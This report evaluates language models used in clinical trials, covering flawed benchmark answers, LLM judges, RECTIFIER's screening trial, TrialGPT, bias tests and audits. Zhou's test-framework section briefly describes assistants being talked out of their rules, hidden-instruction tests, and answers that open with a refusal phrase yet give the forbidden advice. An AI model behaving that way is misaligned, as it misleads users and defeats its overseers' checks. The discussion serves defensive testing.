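A test sometimes marks a model's correct answer wrong because the reference answer is wrong. MedCalc-Bench is a public test in which models read a patient's history and calculate one of 55 medical scores. Its creators used GPT-3.5 to match patients with scores, GPT-4 to extract the facts and computer scripts to do the arithmetic. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

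The researchers had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate each score five times from the patient's history, without access to the original answer. They normally kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed, which left 887 cases. Three doctors then worked out the scores for 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most. The new answers matched the doctors' scores in 37 cases (74%) and the original answers in 10 (20%).

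The mistakes were of several kinds. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a value that no living patient could have. One script counted part of a coma score twice. One question asked for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The right answer was that the correction didn't apply, but the original benchmark couldn't accept that answer. A trial's reference set should likewise accept "the chart doesn't say" as an answer.

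Ye and colleagues graded four recent models, which scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original answers than against the corrected ones. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because a model produced most of the corrected answers, and the tested models may share some of its mistakes. The 20% figure comes from the most disputed cases, so it does not describe the whole benchmark. Only one doctor reviewed each of the 50 cases, and that doctor could have been wrong.

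Even so, the study shows why a hospital should be careful about letting a model write its reference answers. If those answers are wrong, a good model can fail the test, and a bad model can pass by making the same mistakes. Errors in the reference answers matter most when the pass mark is strict. If a test includes 60 patients marked as eligible and allows no misses, a perfect model can fail because the readers marked one of them wrongly.

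To find mistakes in the reference answers, the chart readers should recheck every chart on which the model and the reference answer disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements tends to raise the model's score, because it can show that an apparent error was correct but can't uncover errors among the answers already counted as correct.

### When another model does the marking

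An eligibility question has a definite answer that software can compare with the reference, but a plain-language consent form or safety report summary has many acceptable versions. Older automatic scores count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, and they may barely change when the text omits a "not" or gives the wrong dose. Experts can judge the text properly, but they are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model as the judge.

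A language model works best as a judge when its task is narrow. For example, it can split a summary into individual statements and check whether the source record supports each one. McKinney and colleagues advise using the same judge throughout a study, preferably from a different model family than the model under test, because models can favour their own family's output. They also advise having people mark a sample of the same texts. The rate at which those people agree with each other is a baseline for how often the judge should agree with them.

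Many published studies fall well short of this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used language models as judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the median number in the other 36 was three. Thirty-six of the 49 did no testing for bias. One checked whether the judge treated demographic groups differently, and none checked whether its scores stayed the same over time.

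In the review, judges agreed with experts most closely on structured documentation (0.82 to 0.93 on the studies' various agreement scales) and less on complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). The lower figures may reflect disagreement among the experts rather than errors by the judges. In one large evaluation, a panel of judges agreed with clinicians at 0.47, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43).

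High agreement between two models can also be misleading. If GPT-4 writes a summary and another GPT model marks it, both may lack the same medical knowledge, and the judge will then miss the error. Li and colleagues call this shared ignorance. Using several judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If three judges each make a mistake 15% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, which the review treats as a plausible worst case for judges from one model family, the vote is wrong about 11% of the time.

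They propose testing the judge before relying on it. Reversing the order of two answers, or making an answer longer without improving it, should hardly change its scores. They also suggest periodically giving it a fixed set of cases with known scores and investigating if its results move by more than 5%. These limits are starting points that nobody has validated for clinical work. A larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), covers 134 studies and is somewhat more favourable. Where researchers compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, though it varied by task. Only two of those studies were about extracting structured data, so the review offers little evidence on one of the main uses in trials.

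For a trial, it seems reasonable to let a judge sort large numbers of drafts and compare prompts during development, as long as people mark a sample of both the texts it passes and those it fails. If experts reread 60 summaries that the judge passed and find no serious error, then by the rule of three, up to 5% of the passed summaries could still contain one. That error rate may be acceptable for meeting notes but not for consent forms.

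### Testing for more than wrong answers

A model can answer every test question correctly and still reveal a patient's name or give medical advice it shouldn't. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sets out a broader set of tests, using the example of an assistant built into a clinical research platform. Staff ask the assistant how to use the software, such as how to set a visit window (the range of days in which a participant's visit may take place).

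Zhou divides the assistant into three layers. The guardrail layer checks inputs and outputs, and should block forbidden requests. The prompt and retrieval layer fetches documentation and assembles the prompt. The system layer covers what the user sees and what the software logs. If the assistant gives the wrong visit window, the prompt and retrieval layer may have fetched last year's manual. Testing each layer separately, as well as the whole system, makes such faults easier to locate.

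The framework then attaches tests to six kinds of risk:

| Risk | Example in the assistant | Test | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | It mixes old and current instructions, or leaves out a step | Questions with expert answers; a check of each answer against the retrieved pages | Prompt and retrieval |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | It comments on a patient's care when it should only explain the software | Requests for forbidden advice, which it should refuse or redirect | Guardrail |
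| Privacy and security | It repeats an identifier from its documents | Fake identifiers planted in the documents; text with hidden instructions; checks of the logs | All three |
| Bias | It gives large academic centres fuller guidance than small community sites | Paired questions; scores for each group | Prompt and retrieval; system |
| Instability after a change | It refuses less reliably after a switch to a new model version | A frozen set of tests, rerun after each change | Prompt and retrieval; system |
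| Attacks and misuse | A user talks it out of its rules | Red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make it fail | All three |

Software can run many of these tests automatically, but some checks are crude. A program that looks for refusal phrases will pass an answer that begins with "I can't give medical advice" and then gives advice anyway. Zhou rates automation as only moderately suited to subtler content like this, so people still have to read some of the answers.

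In red teaming, people or other models test the defences against attack by looking for inputs that make the assistant break its rules. The team turns some of the successful attacks into permanent tests, so it can check whether a later version has brought back an old fault. Red teaming can't show that no other attack would work.

Zhou proposes a framework but does not measure whether it helps. Zhou promises a case study of the assistant in the abstract, but gives only examples of possible failures. The paper reports no test scores, no count of faults found and no comparison with another way of testing. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations or uses, and suggests studying its effect on defects, incidents and regulatory reviews. The framework sets no pass marks. It is useful as a checklist of what accuracy tests leave out, but there is no evidence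 yet that teams using it release safer software.

### Paired cases

The bias tests in the framework include pairs of cases that are identical except for one demographic detail. For a prescreening model, the team could take a chart, change the patient from a man to a woman, and run both versions. The model's answer should stay the same unless the protocol gives a reason for it to change. For example, a trial may exclude pregnant women, and some formulas for kidney function depend on sex. A doctor therefore has to check each pair for such reasons, and for details that no longer make sense, such as a prostate operation in the woman's chart.

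The team also has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. Suppose the model gives different answers in 8 of 100 pairs. If it also changes its answer on 7 of 100 charts when the team runs the same chart twice, the 8 differences alone are weak evidence of bias. The direction of the differences matters more. A split of four and four would suggest noise, but if the model rejected the woman and accepted the man in all eight pairs, a result that lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

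Paired cases only detect differences caused by the altered detail. If a hospital writes shorter notes about patients who need an interpreter, the model may miss more of them even if mentions of their language or ethnicity don't affect its output. Changing those mentions won't reveal this problem. Testers can find it by comparing miss rates between real groups of patients, but they need about 60 eligible patients in each group, even if the model misses none of them.

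For an assistant like Zhou's, the relevant detail may be the site asking the question rather than anything about patients. The same question can come from a large university hospital in one version and a small clinic in the other, and an expert can check whether both answers include every necessary step.

### A frozen set of tests

Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. That version changes if the developer replaces the model, the hospital edits the prompt, or someone adds a manual to the documents the software searches. Zhou recommends keeping a small set of important cases and past failures and rerunning it after such changes. The wording of the answers may change, but the facts should still be right and the system should still refuse the requests it refused before.

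The team should compare the versions case by case, because two versions with similar scores can make different errors. Suppose the old version gets 190 of 200 cases right and the new one gets 188. The new version may have fixed eight old errors and made ten new ones. If all ten are missed drug allergies, the hospital shouldn't release it.

Zhou suggests full retesting for a new model provider and a smaller selection of tests for minor prompt edits. The smaller selection saves money, but Zhou also notes that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the output. Rerunning tests costs little when software can score the answers, so a hospital could reasonably run all of those every time and select only among the tests that need an expert reader. Retesting also has to continue during the trial, because the records can change.

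A frozen test set gradually becomes less useful if the developers can see it. Each time they change the prompt to pass a failed case, the set becomes more like the charts they used to write the prompt. A hospital can keep a second set that the developers never see and use it only before major releases.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the model works on live records alongside the existing process, and the team records its output without acting on it. The team can then see what happens when laboratory results arrive late or a scanned letter is unreadable, which tests on old records can't show. McKinney and colleagues place this silent testing between tests on old records and randomised comparisons with routine care.

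Suppose that in a shadow run staff find 40 eligible patients and the model finds 45, including 36 of the same people. The model missed four patients whom staff found, and staff missed nine whom the model found. If their misses were unrelated, the estimated total would be 40 × 45 / 36 = 50 eligible patients, leaving only one that both missed. But long, badly organised charts are hard for both people and models, so the number both missed is probably higher. To estimate it, someone has to read a random sample of the charts that both rejected.

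A shadow run can also take a long time. A hospital that sees five eligible patients a month would take a year to see 60, and the trial may have finished recruiting by then. For rare conditions, a shadow run is more useful for finding practical faults than for measuring the miss rate.

A shadow run may need an exception to the rule that staff don't act on the model's output when the task is finding adverse events. If the model flags a life-threatening reaction that staff have overlooked, someone should check on the patient. The plan for the shadow run should name a doctor to review such alerts, and the team should record each one so that it can still count what staff would have missed without the model.

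Staff don't see the model's output during a shadow run, so the run can't show how they will use it. They may trust it too much, or ignore it after a week of false alarms. For models that directly influence what users do, Zhou suggests a limited rollout with close monitoring and stopping rules that the team writes in advance. During the rollout, the team can measure errors, near misses and how long the work takes. If it collects the same figures for a group that works without the model, it can start to find out whether the model reduces errors or just moves them elsewhere.

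## Do good test results hold up in live trials?

RECTIFIER is one of the few language models that have been tested both on old charts and in a randomised comparison inside a working trial. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, built it to prescreen patients for COPILOT-HF, a trial of two ways of adjusting heart failure drugs through remote care.

### RECTIFIER on old charts

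*Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance* (Unlu, Shin and colleagues, 2024), later published in *NEJM AI*, describes the first test. The hospital's coded data was enough to settle ten of COPILOT-HF's 23 eligibility criteria, but staff had to look for the other 13 in clinic notes. The average patient had 120 notes from the past two years, so giving GPT-4 all of them would have been slow and expensive. RECTIFIER cuts the notes into passages of up to 1,000 tokens, finds the three closest in meaning to each question, and gives GPT-4 only those. GPT-4 then answers yes or no.

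The team wrote RECTIFIER's prompts using 100 patients' charts, checked revisions to them on 282 more, and scored the final version on another 1,894. One blinded expert clinician supplied the reference answers. The researchers compared RECTIFIER with the trained but unlicensed staff who had already screened the same patients.

For 1,509 patients there were enough answers to decide overall eligibility. RECTIFIER found 92.3% of the eligible patients and correctly ruled out 93.9% of the ineligible ones. Staff found 90.1% and ruled out 83.6%. The results for six of the criteria show where the difference came from:

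| Criterion | Patients who met it | Staff accuracy | RECTIFIER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic heart failure | 1,374 of 1,654 | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Active chemotherapy | 72 of 1,469 | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Severe aortic valve disease | 25 of 1,482 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Type 1 diabetes | 11 of 1,201 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Dialysis | 3 of 1,414 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Pregnant or breastfeeding | 1 of 1,418 | 100% | 100% |

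RECTIFIER did clearly better than the staff on only one of the 13 criteria, symptomatic heart failure, which is also the one that most needs judgement. One patient was an older woman with obesity, breathlessness, swollen legs and raised pressures in her heart. Her doctor had ruled out heart failure solely because a blood test was normal, and the staff member followed the doctor's note. RECTIFIER, which uses GPT-4, answered that she did have heart failure. Unlu and colleagues think this was correct, since the blood test is unreliable in people with obesity, but they could not tell how GPT-4 reached its answer.

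The near-perfect scores further down the table mean much less. A program that always answered "no" would score 98.3% on valve disease, and the 100% for pregnancy depends on a single patient.

The results also depended heavily on how the questions were grouped into prompts. Asking each question separately cost about 10 cents per patient. Putting all the exclusion questions into one prompt cut this to 2 cents, but sensitivity fell to 73.7% and specificity to 77.9%, which would make the tool worse than a hospital's own staff.

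### RECTIFIER in a working trial

The same team then ran a randomised comparison within COPILOT-HF and published the results as a research letter in *JAMA* in February 2025. A database search found 4,476 potentially eligible patients, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to manual or AI-assisted screening. According to slides by Blood, one of the investigators, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials*, staff spent the same number of hours each week on each arm. The trial therefore compared how much each method achieved with the same amount of staff time.

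In the manual arm, staff read the charts themselves. In the other arm RECTIFIER read them first, and staff then made what the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, calls "an abbreviated final review". Staff who did not know which arm a patient came from then phoned the eligible patients and invited them to join. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* and HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) report the results:

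| | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The hazard ratio for being found eligible was 1.78, so at any given point the AI-assisted process found eligible patients at about 1.78 times the manual rate.

Most of this gain probably came from speed. Blood's slides also break down eligibility by sex, and the rates are between 20% and 22% in both arms. If those are shares of the patients that staff or the tool actually screened, the manual arm got through only about 1,300 of its 2,234 charts, while the AI-assisted arm got through nearly all of its own. In that case, the tool read more charts but found about the same proportion of eligible patients among them. Reading more charts helps a trial that is short of staff, but a site that already reads every chart would gain much less.

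The enrolment figures are less certain because they are small. By the usual formula, 35 enrolments against 19 is compatible with a true ratio between 1.05 and 3.2. Ozan Unlu, the lead author, said that AI "could almost halve the time it takes to complete enrollment in a trial". That would be true only where screening is the main cause of delay. In both arms, more than nine in ten eligible patients did not enrol, for reasons that faster screening does not address. *From matching to facilitation*, a July 2026 article on cancer trials, argues that matching is no longer the main bottleneck, because fewer than 5% of adult cancer patients enrol in trials and that share has barely changed in two decades.

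### What the randomised comparison leaves open

The live trial measured how fast staff reached decisions and how many patients enrolled, but not how many of the decisions were right. The retrospective study had an expert's answers for comparison, whereas the live trial counted patients as eligible if the process classified them as eligible.

This matters because the mix of patients had changed. In the retrospective study 77% of the scored patients were eligible, so about 98% of those RECTIFIER passed really were eligible. If only one patient in five is eligible, as the live figures suggest, the same sensitivity and specificity give

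0.923 × 0.2 / (0.923 × 0.2 + 0.061 × 0.8) ≈ 0.79.

About a fifth of the patients on the tool's list would then be ineligible, and staff would have to find them in a shortened review. They may have done this very well, but the trial had no arm in which RECTIFIER worked alone and none in which staff fully reviewed its list, so the result reflects the combined work of the tool and the staff. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes oncology research on the separate question of how much a human reviewer adds.

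Staff reviewed the patients whom RECTIFIER passed, but neither the hospital's account nor the registry entry mentions anyone rechecking those it ruled out. If its sensitivity was still 92.3%, and all 458 patients were truly eligible, it would have missed about 40 more. This is a weak argument against using the tool, because the manual arm seems to have left some 900 charts unread, which at the same eligibility rate would have contained nearly 200 eligible patients. Without results from such a recheck, though, nobody knows the live miss rate or which kinds of patient the tool tends to miss.

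RECTIFIER and the staff ruled out roughly 1,700 patients in the AI-assisted arm. Checking whether they had missed eligible patients would have taken fairly little work. Someone could have reread a random 300 of those charts in 50 hours, at ten minutes a chart. If none of the 300 patients had been eligible, the rule of three would have put the total number missed at no more than about 17, with 95% confidence.

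The stakes were also low, because COPILOT-HF compares ways of managing established drugs, and enrolling the wrong patient would usually do less harm than in a trial of a new and toxic one. The people who built the tool tested it themselves, in a single health system. Unlu, Blood and their colleague Samuel Aronson disclosed recently acquired equity in a company called AIwithCare, and Blood has a pending patent on retrieval-augmented generation for medical data. Random assignment and blinded phone calls protect the result from many kinds of bias, but a repeat by an independent team would be very valuable.

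### Finding trials for a patient

Prescreening starts with a trial and looks for patients, but a doctor usually starts with one patient and has to search hundreds of trials. TrialGPT, from the US National Institutes of Health, is the best-known tool for matching a patient to trials, and its newest version has had a small live test.

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, used TrialGPT 2.0 with a University of Illinois Cancer Center board that suggests trials for patients based on the genetics of their tumours. For 27 cases between February and July 2026, the system and the board's usual reviewers separately searched about 1,900 trials. The board then reviewed both sets of results and chose which trials to recommend. The system alone had found 69% of the recommended trials. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose by 90.9%,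 which must mean from 11 to 21, given the 27 cases.

That is a large effect, and the explanation may be the same as for RECTIFIER: no reviewer has time to read 1,900 trial descriptions for each patient. However, before enrolling, a recommended patient still has to pass screening and agree to take part, and the trial needs a free place. Twenty-seven cases at one hospital are also too few to estimate how often the system suggests something harmful.

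In the larger retrospective part of the study, the system's top ten contained at least one trial that a clinician would recommend in about 91% of 288 cases. But 100 of those cases came from a site with only nine trials, so the top ten could include all of them. Another 144 came from a site with 17 trials. At every site except the one with nine trials, clinicians judged only trials that the system had ranked highly, so a suitable trial ranked lower would not have counted as a miss. Fang and colleagues also report that the system cut clinicians' screening time by 55%.

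There was much less evidence for the original TrialGPT, published in November 2024. Association of Health Care Journalists' *NIH's TrialGPT algorithm uses AI to match patients to clinical trials* (2025) reports that its developers tested it on 183 synthetic patients, whose cases doctors had written from real medical data. It could narrow the search to under 6% of the available trials and still keep over 90% of the relevant ones, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Its answers on individual criteria were 87.3% accurate, and it cut users' screening time by 42.6%. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review from August 2026, repeats those two figures and adds that nobody has yet shown that such gains carry over to routine work at trial sites.

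In *Translating evidence into practice*, Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) tried the original system on real records at a hospital in San Antonio. They reversed its search to look for patients for a single trial, and replaced the commercial model with Mistral 7B, a small open model that could run on the hospital's own computers. They then applied it to the notes of 149 patients whom one specialist had seen over a year. The system found nine of the eleven eligible patients, a sensitivity of 81.8%, and wrongly marked three others as eligible. Because so few patients were eligible, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 52% to 95%.

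One of the three false alarms was a patient with a recent worsening of heart disease, whom the protocol excluded for safety. The tool's specificity was 97.8%, but specificity counts all false alarms equally, so it doesn't show that this one was potentially dangerous.

Syed and colleagues also report that the system found nine of eleven eligible patients, while a human screener found four. The screener reviewed only 55 patients whom the system had already picked out as moderate or strong candidates, so the comparison doesn't measure how well manual screening would have done without the tool. The selection did not hide any of the system's misses, because all eleven eligible patients were among the 55. The screener's result was poor, but it came from one person and a very small sample.

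Other live results are harder to interpret. The ASCO Post's *LLM Tool Significantly Reduces Participant Screening Burdens* describes a system that searched for patients for a phase III trial in polycythemia vera, a rare blood cancer. It identified about seven times as many candidates as staff had found in the previous twelve months, and research staff confirmed that every one was eligible. But the comparison was with an earlier period, not a randomised group, so other changes may have contributed to the increase. Staff also confirmed only the patients the system listed, which doesn't show how many eligible patients it missed. New tools are still appearing without live testing. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (August 2026) describes one that emails the investigator when a patient's record is unclear, and it has been tested only on synthetic cases.

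### Adjudicating outcomes and reading safety reports

There is less evidence for tasks closer to a trial's result. Fu-LLM, the model that outperformed human adjudicators on telephone interview summaries, worked on data from three centres in a Chinese heart trial. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* also reports that Fu-LLM's performance changed less over time than that of successive versions of GPT-4. But Fu-LLM did only "preadjudication", a first sorting of events. A phone call to the family usually makes clear whether a patient has died, but often not why the patient went into hospital.

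Even human experts often disagree about whether heart failure caused a hospital stay. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* compares investigators' reports with the decisions of expert committees in seven trials. In PARADIGM-HF, a large drug trial, the committee confirmed 96.6% of the deaths that investigators had attributed to heart or blood vessel disease, but only 68.0% of the hospital stays they had attributed to heart failure. Across the seven trials, the confirmation rate for heart failure hospital stays ranged from 61.6% to 88.0%. A model that does well at sorting deaths and hospital stays has not yet been tested on the judgments about cause that doctors disagree on.

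Those percentages also count only the events that an investigator reported, so they leave out any unreported heart failure admission, just as RECTIFIER's live results leave out the patients it ruled out. A trial of a model for adjudication would have to send the experts some of the "no event" cases as well, without telling them what the model had decided.

Zitu and colleagues' review found no tool for immunotherapy adverse events that had been demonstrated prospectively. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies of related tasks in ordinary care that give some reason for caution. In one, by Bischof and colleagues, standard drug-checking software found 280 clinically relevant interactions in real patients' medication lists, while GPT-4 found 80. The software found 85 interactions that can disturb the heart's rhythm, while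 GPT-4 found 8, or 19 when the researchers asked about that danger specifically. Someone reviewing a safety report has to consider whether another drug could have caused the event, so a model that misses most interactions would be unreliable for this work.

Language models have done better at medical coding when they could look things up. Without retrieval, GPT-4 gave exactly the right code for 34% of diagnoses in ICD-10, the system hospitals use for billing and statistics. In a later study of emergency department records, researchers added retrieval, and human reviewers preferred GPT-4's codes to those the hospital's clinicians had assigned. Trials use a different coding system for adverse events, so these results are only a rough guide to how a current tool would perform in a trial.

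### Do some patients get worse matches?

A prescreening tool could work well on average and still miss more patients from some groups. Blood's slides compare the share of patients found eligible in each arm of RECTIFIER's trial. Among Hispanic patients, the share was 9.4% with manual screening and 18.3% with the tool. Among Black patients, it was 14.3% and 17.1%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but even a large one could have gone undetected because 88% of the 4,476 patients were White and only 224 were Hispanic. The comparison also can't show whether the tool misses more eligible patients in one group than in another. Checking that would require rereading the charts the tool ruled out.

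The database search that produced the list excluded some patients before the model could screen them. It required a visit within the past two years, a recent measurement of heart function, and English or Spanish as a language. This excludes people who rarely see a doctor, however the hospital screens the rest.

One small study suggests that AI screening could widen access to trials. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that 36.6% of the 30 patients an AI system found for a heart failure trial were Black, against 7.1% of those recruited in the usual way. In the AI group, 60% had already seen a heart failure specialist, compared with 92.8% of the others. This is probably because routine recruitment takes place in specialist clinics, whereas a chart search covers everyone with a record. However, the samples are very small (7.1% could be one patient in 14), and the article quotes the chief executive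 of the company that sells the system.

Tests with artificial cases are less encouraging. In a study described by Artsi and colleagues, Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4, Gemini and Claude trial-matching tasks that included irrelevant details such as race, income or housing status. Accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points for underrepresented groups, and GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three. EquityGuard, the team's method for separating the information a task needs from demographic signals, improved measures of fairness by 28–32% without reducing overall accuracy.

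Correction helped only in part, since a 10-point gap that shrank by 30% would still be 7 points. Like tests with paired cases, EquityGuard addresses only how labels affect a model's output, not gaps in the notes themselves. It seems that no one has yet tested whether a trial that used it enrolled a fairer mix of patients.

### How far anyone has tested the fixes

EquityGuard is one of many proposed remedies for the faults of language models in medicine. Artsi and colleagues sorted the leading ones into five groups and recorded how far researchers had tested each group by September 2025:

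| Risk | Examples of the remedies | How far tested |
|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses; poor fit with clinical work | Simulated scenarios; smaller models run locally | Simulations at single sites; early pilots |
| Bias | EquityGuard; prompts that remove bias in two stages | Offline tests; pilots with clinicians |
| Unclear liability; unsafe data transfer | Monitoring after launch; software that checks the output's format | Offline tests; early audits of live systems |
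| Hallucination; corrupted training data; coding errors | Retrieval; chain-of-verification | Benchmarks; limited pilots in live systems |
| Loss of trust; overreliance | Training for staff; models tuned for empathy | Invented cases; pilot surveys of patients |

Four of the five groups had evidence only from simulations, benchmarks, surveys or pilots. The fifth, on liability and data transfer, had early audits of systems in everyday use. The table covers patient care in general and rates whole groups rather than single techniques, so a group with a weak rating could include a well-tested method. RECTIFIER, for example, uses retrieval and has been tested in a randomised trial. But that trial compared the whole process with manual screening, so it does not show whether retrieval reduced the number of invented answers.

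Benchmark results for these remedies can also sound better than they are. In chain-of-verification, a model drafts an answer, checks each factual claim in it and then writes a corrected version. On questions that asked for a list, such as people who fit a certain description, this more than doubled the share of correct items, from 17% to 36%, but nearly two-thirds of the items were still wrong.

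## What can an independent audit establish?

The team that built RECTIFIER also tested it, which is a reason to want an independent audit. But "audit" can mean several kinds of check, and some of them would not reveal that a model misses eligible patients.

The GCP definition, as quoted by ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, is a systematic and independent examination of a trial's activities and records. It establishes whether people followed the protocol and the rules and reported the data accurately. The auditor usually works for the sponsor or for a firm that the sponsor hires, so "independent" here means separate from the people running the trial. Regulators, outside researchers and ethics committees do different work:

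| | Who picks the cases | Who pays | What they can examine | Faults they can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's audit of a software supplier | The sponsor's auditor, from what the supplier provides | The sponsor | Procedures, test reports and staff, as far as the contract allows | Untested updates; missing procedures; poor control of access |
| Regulator's inspection | The inspector | The regulator, from public money and industry fees | Trial records that the law entitles it to see | Missing or altered records; broken rules; output that nobody reviewed |
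| Outside team's test of the model | The team, from its own patients | Usually the team's hospital or a research grant | The model's output, but rarely its training data or inner workings | Wrong answers; worse results for some groups |
| Ethics committee review | Nobody, since it mainly reviews plans | The institution, often through fees to sponsors | The protocol, the consent form and a description of the model | Undisclosed uses of patient data; a plan with no human check |

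An audit's findings depend heavily on who picks the cases. If a model gets 10% of charts wrong, an auditor who draws 50 charts at random has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one error. If the supplier picks the 50 charts, the auditor may see no errors.

A sponsor's audit of a supplier mostly covers how the supplier works. A supplier with excellent records of how it built and tested a model could pass even if the model misses a third of eligible patients at a particular hospital. According to ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, GCP now expects sponsors to oversee service providers throughout the engagement, so an audit before signing the contract isn't enough.

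Ethics committee review is not really an audit, because the committee first reviews the model before it has made any errors in the trial. The committee can still refuse approval until the sponsor arranges one of the other checks.

### A manufacturer that relied on AI for its paperwork

In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a small Michigan maker of homeopathic products. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the agency had cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations.

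The letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), followed an inspection in October 2025. The company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records, and had failed to review them as the rules require. Inspectors also found that it had distributed its drugs without first doing process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because it never appeared in its AI agent's output. FDA told the company that if it resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any AI output used for this work.

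The letter is about manufacturing, not clinical trials, and AI was only one of the company's problems. Inspectors also saw insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Some of those products were still on the market and had not expired when FDA sent the letter. The case shows that an inspection can find unreviewed AI output, but it doesn't show that audits prevent it.

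The inspectors learned about the AI agents because the company told them. If a sponsor neither discloses nor records that a model drafted a safety report, an inspector may have no way to tell.

### What outsiders found in the Epic sepsis model

Checking paperwork would probably not have revealed the main problem with the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, supplied by the electronic health records company Epic, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Although it was a statistical formula rather than a language model, its users faced the familiar problem that the supplier's performance figures came from other hospitals.

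*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

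At the score that triggered an alert, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not promptly given antibiotics, the patients an alert could help most.

Michigan's figure of 63% is the area under the curve, and the share of sepsis cases found was 33%. Hospital Pharmacy Europe says the supplier had reported figures of 76–83%, and compares them with the 63% as if all of these were shares of sepsis cases found.

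In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest another reason the tool was less accurate than claimed. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its warnings may have come only after a doctor had started treatment. An auditor who read only Epic's files might have found a well-documented test and no cause for concern.

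The Michigan team could test the model without access to its formula because their hospital already had the model's scores, calculated every 15 minutes, and the patients' records. Hospitals that use a language model for prescreening can do the same kind of test if they keep its output.

A model's results at one hospital may be a poor guide to its results at another, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's original sepsis model gave areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic released a revised version in 2022, and the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The areas under the curve were higher, at 0.82 to 0.92, but the score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's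 alert threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

### Looking for patterns in the errors

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for finding where a medical AI system fails, as well as how often. It defines a failure mode as a tendency to fail under particular conditions. A prescreening model that misses 5% of eligible patients at random slows the trial's recruitment a little. But if that 5% is nearly everyone whose records arrived as scanned letters, the hospital has a specific problem it can fix.

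The auditor first defines what the system is for and what harm it could do, then maps the components and people that could introduce errors. For prescreening, these would include the database search, the scanner, the prompt and the nurse who reads the list. The auditor then collects relevant documents, tests the system, and decides what to change. Testing includes reading the errors for unexpected patterns, comparing groups of patients, and red teaming. The auditor also uses a technique from engineering: listing the ways the system could fail and ranking them to decide which to address first.

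An audit of this kind examined a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that the audit identified several failure modes and that the system found fewer fractures than expected at the threshold its testers had fixed in advance. Because the audit took place before clinical use, these problems could be corrected without recalling patients.

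Developers and hospitals can both carry out such audits. A developer can use the results to change the model, while a hospital, which usually can't do that, can send all the scanned letters to a nurse instead. Liu and colleagues therefore want the two to share responsibility and exchange findings. They also caution that listing possible failures helps people think about risk but doesn't certify a system as acceptable.

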